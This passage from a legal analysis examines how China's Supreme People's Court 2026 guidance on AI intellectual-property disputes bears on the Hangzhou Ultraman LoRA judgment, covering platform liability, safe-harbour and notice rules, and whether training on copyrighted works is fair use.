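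The treatment of open-source software is also similar. A developer who provides code modules free of charge, and discloses their functions and safety risks, may avoid liability when others use them to infringe. According to the drafters' commentary, as summarised by An (2026) in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally have little control over later use. The Hangzhou court had distinguished the platform from open-source developers for much the same reasons. These similarities do not prove that the drafters borrowed from Hangzhou. 人民法院报 reports that they reviewed cases in the national database and consulted local courts, but no account of the drafting names the Ultraman LoRA case.

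Li Jian's examples of unfair competition were businesses that use AI-generated material to fake traffic and reviews, or that make false advertisements with swapped faces. These examples all involve deception, so they do not support the rights holder's argument on appeal that a general training service was itself unfair competition, though they do not rule it out.

The most important question for the Hangzhou case is whether a platform can still be liable before anyone complains. The new document applies the safe harbour in Article 1195 of the Civil Code to generative AI by analogy. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) presents this as a general limit on providers' liability, on the grounds that they cannot foresee every prompt or review every result.

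人民法院报 describes the rule more narrowly. It says the rule applies when AI output violates personality rights, such as reputation and privacy, and that copyright has the separate list of factors. CCTV's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？最高法发文明确* (2026) describes the rule on malicious prompts more broadly, as covering harm to others. Under that rule, the user is liable, and so is the provider if it fails to stop the output or block the prompts after being notified. CCTV introduces this rule, too, as part of the protection of personality rights.

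The outcome of a case like the one in Hangzhou could depend on whether a platform is liable only if it ignores a notice, or also if it should have known about the infringement. The Hangzhou platform blocked Ultraman once it learned of the suit, and no account mentions an earlier complaint. It would have had a strong defence under the first rule, but it lost because it should have known already.

Officials explaining the document said that users infringe if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generate something substantially similar without an excuse such as fair use. In the published explanations, they gave no equivalent test for platforms, but they told courts in copyright cases to decide whether each party was at fault. Carelessness is a form of fault. Article 1197 of the Civil Code also makes an online service liable with its user if it knew or should have known of the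 infringement and did not take the necessary measures. As a court opinion, the document cannot repeal that article, so the basis of the Hangzhou judgment very probably survives.

Even so, some judges now describe the law mainly in terms of notice. On 13 November 2026 the Jinshan court presented the Medusa case as a typical case, an official label that the Ultraman LoRA case is not known to have. 上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026) quotes Jinshan judge Tang Ruoyu as saying that a platform need not pay compensation if it promptly removes or blocks infringing content after notice. The appeal court's reasoning was more complex, because it also relied on the platform's earlier precautions and on how hard the infringement was to see. A platform that took Tang's statement literally might wait for complaints even while a famous character filled its homepage, and the Hangzhou judgment shows the risk of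 doing so.

The Jinshan court also released a white paper at that event. It reviews 9,086 disputes over services to producers that the court accepted between January 2023 and September 2026, so it is unlikely to support the Hangzhou case. The news report does not mention the Hangzhou judgment in connection with either the white paper or the Medusa case.

The fair use remark has gained no official endorsement either. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the September document does not settle whether training on copyrighted works infringes. According to An's summary of the drafters' commentary, supporters of an exemption argued that training resembles human learning, does not usually reproduce the works, and would become very expensive if developers had to ask every owner for permission. Opponents answered that models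 sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the present fair use rules cannot cover training.

人民法院报 reports that, until they can write a rule, the drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and official answers to judges' questions. The Hangzhou judgment could become one of those cases, although the Shanghai judgment now gives the Supreme People's Court a different way to permit training, one that does not require expanding fair use.
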